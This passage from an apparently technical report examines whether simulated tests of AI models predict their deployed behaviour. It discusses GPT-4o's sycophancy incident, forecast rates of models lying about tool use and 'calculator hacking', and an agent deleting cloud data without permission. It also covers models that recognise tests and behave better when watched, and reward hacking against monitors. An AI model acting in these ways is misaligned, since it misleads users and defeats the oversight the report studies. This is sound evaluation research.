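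The reply works well for the result on private benchmarks, because the explanation is one line of arithmetic and outsiders could test it. An evaluator with public and private versions of a medical benchmark could score the same models on both. If the private scores follow the models' general reasoning scores more closely than the public scores do, the private questions may be giving the kind of accidental credit seen in the simulation. The reply is weaker for a claim about how companies would respond to audits if the only evidence is a language model's behavior. Such a claim would need a mechanism that researchers could state and check without the language model.

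## Checking forecasts against what happened after release

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within three days and began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

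OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its review. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the chatbot's memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Offline tests of the combined model generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. No test in the review tracked sycophancy, and although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

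### How harmless changes can combine

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing the changes one at a time could miss this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points to the flattering answer's relative score. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher, so training reinforces honest answers. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Even a small gap can matter, because if half the answers in a GRPO group are flattering and the answers differ in no other way, each flattering answer gets an advantage of +1, however small the gap in reward.

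Three changes can be combined in eight ways, but testing each change separately covers only the old version and the three versions with a single change. A team can train the full combination next, and train versions that each leave out one change only if a problem appears. In the example, leaving out either change would make honesty advantageous again.

OpenAI tested the full combination but did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor substitute for that measure because thumbs-up ratings were both part of the new reward and one of the test's measures of success. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

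The simulated-user experiments of 2024 had found a similar problem, as models trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to please some users in ways that harmed them. But the experiments did not forecast this event, and they gave no predicted rate of such behaviour in GPT-4o to compare with what happened after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Developers have reason to trust a simulation if its forecasts could have been wrong but match what happens after release. Before releasing the model, the developer records the expected rate of each behaviour and leaves it fixed, because a good match proves little if the forecast can still be adjusted once the outcome is known. After release, the developer measures real behaviour in the same way as in the simulation and compares the results with the forecast. If the measurement methods differ, a mismatch could come from the graders instead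 of the simulation.

OpenAI has tried this with a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers sample recent conversations with the previous model, keep each one up to a user's message, and delete everything after it. They call the part they keep a *prefix*.
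2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so they could make forecasts for the last three. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and chats with attached files.

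GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using one grader makes the comparison fair, but the comparison doesn't reveal faults in the grader because they affect both rates.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests couldn't detect a change because none of the models had failed on any of the prompts. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the existing tests in 7. Across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of changes this large.

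OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. To judge whether that is good, we need to compare it with a simple alternative, such as assuming that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

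Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast's median error, calculated from the published rates, is also a factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the no-change forecasts. Both correlations are high mainly because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would reproduce those differences.

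The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | No-change forecast | Simulation's forecast | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools came within 5% of the real rate, even though that rate more than tripled. The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a large fall, but the behaviour became more common, and its real rate was 21 times the forecast.

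Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But this comparison includes only behaviours for which the no-change forecast was wrong. Before release, a developer can't identify those behaviours, but can see which changes the simulation predicts. The simulation predicted that eight behaviours would change by at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's real rates, and its forecast was closer than the no-change forecast for only four of them.

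How far the forecasts can be trusted also depends on when they were made and how they were checked. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler forecasts. One was a rate entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast for fabricated facts look much worse than it was. Correcting the other weakened the evidence that the simulation predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. A team should therefore check and freeze the simple forecasts as carefully as its own.

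### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again, using prefixes from its own post-release conversations. Any difference between this simulation and GPT-5.4's real rates comes from the environment. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between the two simulations comes from the mix of conversations.

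Suppose the real rate is 40 in 100,000. The simulation gives 20 on the new model's conversations and 30 on the old model's. The environment halved the rate, and the older conversations raised it by half. The forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33 because the two errors partly cancel. A team that fixed only the conversation mix would get a forecast of 20, which is further from the real rate.

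For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this. If they are right about the cause, it is easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

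A developer can check the environment before a release by running the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its known rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to attribute to chance.

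OpenAI then forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing simulations of the two models. If the environment halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. But an error that affects only the new model makes the ratio wrong, which is a real possibility when that model uses its tools differently.

According to the same report, OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. Keeping a working copy of the old simulation and its graders would have avoided this, though it would have required some storage and upkeep.

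### Simulating work with tools

Replay is harder when the model edits files or runs programs, because a recording has no response to a new command, and an unreleased model could do real harm on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, the original tool results, a database of other results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time.

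OpenAI used this method on its employees' coding tasks and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed increases of similar size. The match is encouraging, but some of the prefixes came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was helped by conversations from nearly the same model.

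OpenAI still uses the method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models may detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the results therefore need repeated checks against live behaviour.

### One reply from a finished model

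Deployment Simulation tests a finished model on a single reply. It leaves out retraining, because nobody rates the simulated replies and the model doesn't learn from them. It also leaves out how users adapt, because the simulation stops before the user can respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders looked for misbehaviour in a single reply, so those experiments are weak evidence about gradual changes in what users want or believe.

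A team can still use the method to compare two feedback rules by training a model under each and having both reply to the same prefixes. With a grader for sycophancy, this test might well have exposed the problem with GPT-4o before release. It would not have covered the rest of the closed loop, in which flattered users' later ratings train the next model. Studying that requires simulated users, whose reactions are much less reliable than real prefixes.

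Old conversations also contain few examples of rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a simulation of one million replies has a 90% chance of containing no examples.

Audits for new kinds of misbehaviour have a similar limit. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind with a rate above about 3 in 100,000, assuming the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but that behaviour was fairly common.

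Conversations with an older model are least useful when the new model allows a new kind of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for a long time. Limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these incidents and found that improving a model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in production. For such a model, a small supervised release provides the conversations that a simulation needs.

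### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually can't see a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to share their chats. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour in the rewritten replies with those in OpenAI's private data.

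Williams and colleagues ran the same comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to tell a common failure from a rare one, but should not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

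WildChat is weakest for work that involves tools or many steps. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. For the six behaviours most closely connected with tool use or multi-step work, including lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat still elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

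Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for predictions of concealed uncertainty, where it became about three times as large.

Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for misalignment, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the two tests agree with each other, but the researchers had live data to check them against only for OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit those models better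 than others. Another developer could find out whether this is true for its own models by repeating the comparison with its private data.

### Screening a bank's support agents

Replaying old conversations preserves the user's real words but stops after one reply. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) instead simulated whole customer support conversations for Nubank, a digital bank. A language model plays the customer, and simulated tools return made-up account data, so the AI agent can act without touching real accounts. The results help decide which new versions of the agent to test live.

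The researchers first checked the simulator, Snowglobe, on four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already released. They compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones per version, using the same automated graders for five kinds of failure.

| Version | Average failure rate with real customers | Average failure rate with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
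| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.74. This is modest evidence because, with only four versions, a random order would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which a language model received similar information but no detailed plan for the conversations, ranked the best version last.

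Like the simulated customers in τ-bench, Snowglobe's wrote far more than real ones, typically 111 words per conversation compared with 19.

Alcobaça and colleagues then used the simulator to develop a new agent for a wider range of card requests. The agent's fifth version transferred simulated customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.90 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old delivery agent. A satisfaction score based on how likely customers were to recommend the service rose by 36.69 points. These large improvements don't directly test the simulation's forecast, because the simulation compared two versions of the new agent, while the live test compared the new agent with the old one.

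A second live test is closer to a direct check. To find a replacement for GPT-5.2, the new agent's underlying model, the researchers tried 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model. It left fewer simulated conversations incomplete than GPT-5.2 (22.6% compared with 37.6%) but failed far more often at looking up a card's status (35.2% compared with 2.4%), so they revised its instructions before the live test. With real customers, the share of sessions completed without a request for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change measurably.

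The simulation had found a good candidate and exposed a weakness early enough to work on it. Its tools were mocks, so it could not test the bank's real systems.

These live tests also left out the rejected configurations, some of which might have done just as well with real customers. If so, the screening added less than the results suggest. Nubank could check by also giving a small group of customers a mid-ranked configuration with no known safety problem. If that configuration did as well as the winner, the simulator's ranking would deserve less trust.

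## Deciding whether a result carries over to deployment

Before adopting the option that did best in its simulator, Nubank could test it on real customers. A team that has compared two feedback rules in a sandbox often can't run such a test and has to judge whether the better rule will also be better in deployment. When a finding fails to carry over, it is usually for one of four reasons: people change in response to the model, the model recognises that it is being tested, the failure is too rare to appear in the sandbox, or the deployed model and its flaws differ from those in the sandbox.

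### When people respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the predicted outcome. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on recent defaults, the data seem to confirm the old prediction.

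Users' ratings can create the same loop. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot every month on ratings and measures how flattering each version is. Users reward an amount *m* of flattery whatever the current model does. Each unit of flattery in the current model adds another *e* units to the next one, because people come to expect it:

next = m + e × current

Flattery stops changing when its next value equals its current value, which happens at *m*/(1 − *e*). The table shows flattery as a multiple of *m*, starting from a model that doesn't flatter at all.

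| Retraining | e = 0.3 | e = 0.9 | e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 4.69 | 7.72 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 7.18 | 21.4 |
| Eventually | 1.43 | 10 | Never settles |

A sandbox that assumes e = 0.3 predicts that flattery will end up at 1.43m. If the true value of e is 0.9, flattery ends up seven times as high. The first retraining gives the same result in both cases, so a test with only one round of retraining can't distinguish between them.

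The team can estimate the strength of the feedback, *e*, from how fast the changes shrink. If *e* = 0.9, flattery rises by 0.90m at the second retraining and 0.81m at the third, and 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that three successive models are enough to recover *e* this way, even if the process never settles. But the proof assumes perfect measurements. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.05m, the estimate of *e* has a standard error of about 0.13, so the team can't tell 0.9 from 1.1 without more rounds or more precise measurements. Hardt also shows that the method fails if users' tastes or the strength of the feedback drift over time.

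An average over all users can hide a runaway loop. Suppose *e* is 0.3 for 98% of users and 1.1 for the other 2%, and the model treats the two groups differently, as the models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to do. After six retrainings, average flattery is 1.55m, close to what the team expected. After 30, it is 4.7m and growing faster with each retraining, and almost all the growth has come from the small group. The team should estimate *e* separately for any group it has reason to worry about.

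Hardt's remedy is *regularisation*, an extra penalty δ that pulls each new model's predictions towards zero. The rule becomes next = (m + e × current)/(1 + δ), which settles whenever *e* lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With e = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, flattery settles at 2.5m instead of growing forever. The penalty also weakens the part of the signal that doesn't depend on the model, so some useful learning is lost. Another remedy is to keep some training data that the model hasn't influenced. A survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes a proof that generative models retrained on their own output settle if that output makes up a small enough share of the training data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that without such limits, there may be no single stable model, or finding it may be computationally very hard.

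A feedback loop may settle on a bad outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. In one version, heads has a 70% chance if the model predicts a 50% chance of heads, and every 10 points added to the prediction add 2 points to the true chance. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is exactly right, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. Yet the model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83%. That prediction is too high, but it pushes the true chance up to 77%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A team that chooses between rules by their predictive accuracy after release may therefore choose the one that influences people more.

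Economists described both halves of this problem in the 1970s. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The over-optimised reward models described earlier are an example. Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting was that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. Similarly, a value of *e* measured under the old feedback rule may be wrong for the new one. For example, users may rate differently if they learn that a thumbs-down removes a feature they like. The team therefore has to measure *e* under each rule it compares.

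### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a sandbox because it recognises that it is being tested. To measure how recognisable OpenAI's tests were, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified seemed to involve users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

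These figures limit how misleading a test could be. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It would then misbehave in 0.01% of test conversations and 0.95% of real ones, which makes misbehaviour about 95 times as common in real conversations as in tests.

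No one has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The copy that judged the transcripts had instructions to look for tests, but a model working on a task may never do so. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning and found explicit statements that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, and in none from ability tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight was more common, appearing in 62% to 76% of samples from the alignment tests. Both were very rare in real use.

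Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it are only loosely connected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six open models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. Mentioning a test may also have little effect on behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute only 4% to 10% of a change in one model's refusals to the text that mentions a test.

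Awareness of being tested changes how some models behave. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and strengthening it reduced such behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found a significant effect on safety, though the effect differed between models.

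Experiments that only change the wording are harder to interpret. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. Mentioning a grader lowered the average compliance rate from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling the model that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If the models had simply behaved better when they expected a test, the second introduction should have raised compliance. Perhaps both introductions act as warnings that make a model more careful.

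For a comparison of feedback rules, the useful check is to run each trained model on pairs of tasks that differ only in their test cues. In this made-up result, the cues reverse the ranking:

| | Hacking with test cues | Hacking without test cues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10% | 30% |
| Rule B | 15% | 18% |

A team that tested only with cues would choose rule A.

Such a reversal is possible because training can change how readily a model notices tests. Heidari and colleagues tracked this in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of test awareness was 0.9% before instruction training, 3.4% after its first stage and 6.1% after the final stage, which trains reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after the first stage and ended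 at 3.2%. If two feedback rules differ in how much they train a model to look for graders, part of one rule's apparent benefit may come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

Removing cues takes care because models may react to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. Nayan and colleagues found that one model, Gemma 2 9B, could tell tests from real use fairly well on ordinary examples, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.51 when half the test prompts looked like casual chat and half the real ones looked like benchmarks. According to *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario around it, so a believable request may help more than invented company names and email threads. Real conversations work well, as the same detector labelled OpenAI's simulated deployments as tests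 at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

### When the failure is rare

If each conversation has a chance *p* of a failure, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A simulation of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. The team would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance.

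A simulation with no failures does not rule out a large number of failures in deployment. If *n* simulated conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One million conversations without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in a million. A service with a billion conversations a week could have almost 3,000 failures a week and still be consistent with that result.

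The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles to 6 in a million. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 also produces 100 false alarms per million, and someone has to read them all to check for real failures, even though there are probably none.

When testing a feedback rule, the number of training runs usually limits what can be concluded more than the number of conversations does. A rule might produce a harmful model only with certain random seeds, and even a million conversations with one trained model won't show what happens with other seeds. If one run in 20 goes wrong, a test of ten runs will miss the problem 60% of the time. Ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence.

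A team can't tell from a data set with no failures whether a failure is rare or never happens. It therefore multiplies the upper bound on the failure rate by the number of conversations expected after release, and considers whether it could accept that many failures. If it couldn't, it needs a different sampling method.

Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*, which includes more of the conversations where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose failures occur once in 10 million conversations, always when users ask about drug doses, and 0.1% of conversations include such questions. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 10,000, so a sample of 100,000 of them contains ten failures on average. Multiplying 10/100,000 by 0.1% gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million, using 100,000 conversations instead of 30 million. But if half the failures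 occur in other conversations, the estimate is half the true rate. A smaller random sample of those other conversations offers some protection against this error.

### When the model is larger or the flaw is new

Researchers test most feedback rules on small models because the tests require many runs. Deng and colleagues' forecasts show that results can carry over across a sevenfold difference in model size, at least within one model family and with the same flaw. There is little direct evidence on feedback rules across wider gaps, and much of the recent work on scale concerns evaluation awareness.

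Research on whether models can detect tests gives mixed support for extrapolating across model sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability grows with model size, following a power law. Nayan and colleagues found a much weaker trend across 37 models. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the detection score, while instruction training added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The studies measured detection in different ways, so both could be right. For a team planning to extrapolate, the second result means that two models of different sizes may also differ in something that matters more than size, such as instruction training.

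Interventions can carry over less well than abilities. Heidari and colleagues strengthened the internal test signal in models of two sizes and rated, from 0 to 3, how much the models mentioned being tested. The score rose by at most about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 0.2 for the 32-billion one. It rose by up to 1.5 for the smaller Qwen3 model, while the larger one gave irregular results and often returned nothing. The researchers intervened at a narrower range of depths in the larger Olmo model and may have missed a more effective one. Even so, a remedy tuned on the small models would have needed retuning on the large ones.

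A model's size can also change whether hacking brings more reward than trying to solve the problem. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the break-even calculation puts the monitor accuracy needed to remove the incentive to hack at 82.5% for a model that solves 35% of the problems and 60% for one that solves 80%. A larger model may therefore hack less under the same penalty, but it may also write hacks that the monitor can't recognise. The calculation doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

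A team can look for these changes by repeating the main comparison at three model sizes. If the better rule's lead shrinks steadily as the models grow, the ranking may reverse at the size of the deployed model. With only two sizes, the team can't tell a trend from chance or from some other difference between the models.

The calculation for clean training runs also applies to flaws. Suppose a team tunes a rule on some planted flaws, and it then works on five new kinds. If those five were a random sample of all the flaws the model might meet, the rule could still fail on up to 45% of them. The real uncertainty is greater, because people choose flaws they can think of. The most informative new flaws come from colleagues who haven't seen the rule, or from exploits that models found on their own in earlier training runs.

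### Adjusting a result for a different setting

Sometimes the team knows how deployment will differ and can correct for it. In the 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when this is possible, which they call *transportability*. In the simplest case, the sandbox and deployment contain the same kinds of task in different proportions:

P\*(hack | do(rule)) = Σ P(hack | do(rule), z) × P\*(z)

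Here *z* is the kind of task, the sum runs over all kinds, and the asterisk marks deployment. The notation *do(rule)* means the team imposes the rule, as in an experiment, instead of observing who happens to use it. The team takes the hacking rate for each kind of task from the sandbox and weights it by how common that kind is in deployment.

Suppose a penalty lowers hacking from 50% to 20% on hard tasks and from 8% to 3% on easy ones. In a sandbox where 80% of tasks are hard, the average reduction is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 percentage points. If only 20% of tasks in deployment are hard, the average reduction there is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points, less than half the reduction in the sandbox.

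The formula is valid only if the penalty works the same way on each kind of task in both settings. To check this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and mark every part that may work differently in deployment. If only the mix of tasks is marked, reweighting is enough. If hacking itself is also marked, for instance because the model hacks less when it recognises a test, no reweighting of sandbox data can give the right answer. The team then needs some data from deployment, or a sandbox without that difference.

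This formula makes two of the earlier problems clear. First, the team has no hacking rate to reweight for a kind of task that never appeared in the sandbox. Second, if users respond to the model, the rule changes the mix of tasks, so the team needs the mix that will exist after release, but today's logs record only the old one.

### Varying the simulator

When the team doesn't know how deployment will differ from the sandbox, it can borrow a technique from robotics called *domain randomisation*. A robot trained in one simulated world may depend on that world's exact friction or lighting, so engineers train it in many worlds with randomly chosen settings, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range.

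The same variation can show where a test's conclusion about a feedback rule stops holding. In the flattery loop, suppose rule A uses only ratings from the chatbot's users, while rule B takes half its ratings from people who have never used the chatbot. Rule B halves *e*, but suppose the non-users judge more hastily, which raises *m* by half. Flattery then settles at m/(1 − e) under rule A and 1.5m/(1 − e/2) under rule B.

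| e among users | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11m | 1.58m |
| 0.3 | 1.43m | 1.76m |
| 0.5 | 2.00m | 2.00m |
| 0.7 | 3.33m | 2.31m |
| 0.9 | 10.00m | 2.73m |

Rule A is better when *e* is below 0.5, and rule B is better when it is above. To choose between them, the team only needs good evidence about which side of 0.5 *e* is on, not an accurate value. In the table, wrongly choosing B adds at most 0.5m of flattery, whereas wrongly choosing A can add more than 7m, so a cautious team would choose B unless it was confident that *e* was low.

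This method can vary only what the simulator contains. If simulated users can't leave for a competitor, changing the settings can't show what happens when real users leave. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about robotics, where randomisation can reduce the error in moving from simulation to reality, but researchers still have to state what they left out.

### Which claims survive

The five kinds of claim introduced earlier depend on the real world to different degrees, so each of these problems damages them differently.

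| Claim | People respond | Model recognises the test | Failure is rare | Larger model or new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An effect can occur | Survives | Survives | Survives if the sandbox produced one case | Survives for the model tested |
| Direction | Usually survives if the feedback only amplifies the effect | Survives if cues affect all runs alike | Unknown for rare harms | Needs a repeat with other sizes and flaws |
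| Ranking | Fails if the rules differ enough in feedback strength | Fails if one rule teaches more test recognition | Unknown if the rules differ mainly in rare harms | May reverse |
| Timing | Fails if *e* is wrong | Uncertain | Fails if the start depends on a rare event | Needs data from the target model |
| Rate in the world | Fails without a good estimate of *e* | Fails if the model acts on recognition | Only an upper bound | Fails |

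Results in the top row are reliable only when they are positive. A model that cheats in an obvious test shows that cheating can occur. If it doesn't cheat, the team has learned little, because the model may have recognized the test, cheating may be rare, or the model's size may explain the result.

Singh and colleagues propose wording that keeps a claim within these limits by naming the sandbox, its assumptions, the measurements, the range of scenarios and the uncertainty, then stating what the result supports but does not prove. A team might write: "In 20 paired runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on short Python problems with one planted flaw, the penalty reduced the number of runs that ended in hacking from 18 to 7. This supports, but does not prove, the claim that it would reduce hacking in the company's coding assistant, which is larger and will meet other flaws." Readers can see from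 the second sentence that the next two experiments to ask for are one with a larger model and one with other flaws.

### More simulation, a small trial or a regulatory sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe stages of testing that run from fixed benchmarks through simulation to supervised field trials and monitoring after release. They warn against treating these stages as a ranking of quality. Each stage removes a different simplification and introduces a different risk, so the choice of what to do next should depend on what could still overturn the result.

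More simulation makes sense while the doubt is about something the simulator can vary, such as model size, the type of flaw, test cues or the share of vulnerable users. It is also the right choice when a failure could cause serious, irreversible harm. It stops being useful once the answer depends on a number that can only be measured with real people. In the example of rules A and B, simulation cannot show whether *e* is above 0.5.

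A small trial can show whether a sandbox result carries over to deployment, but only if it reproduces the loop in which a model influences users and then learns from their ratings. Suppose 1% of users get the new chatbot and the developer retrains it on everyone's ratings. Only 1% of the ratings then reflect its influence, so a true *e* of 0.9 would look like 0.009. To avoid this, the trial model should learn only from the people who use it. Tastes may also drift for other reasons, so a comparison group should use a second model that the developer retrains equally often under the old rule. The trial needs at least three retrainings, separate results for vulnerable users, and a level of harm, chosen in advance, at which it stops.

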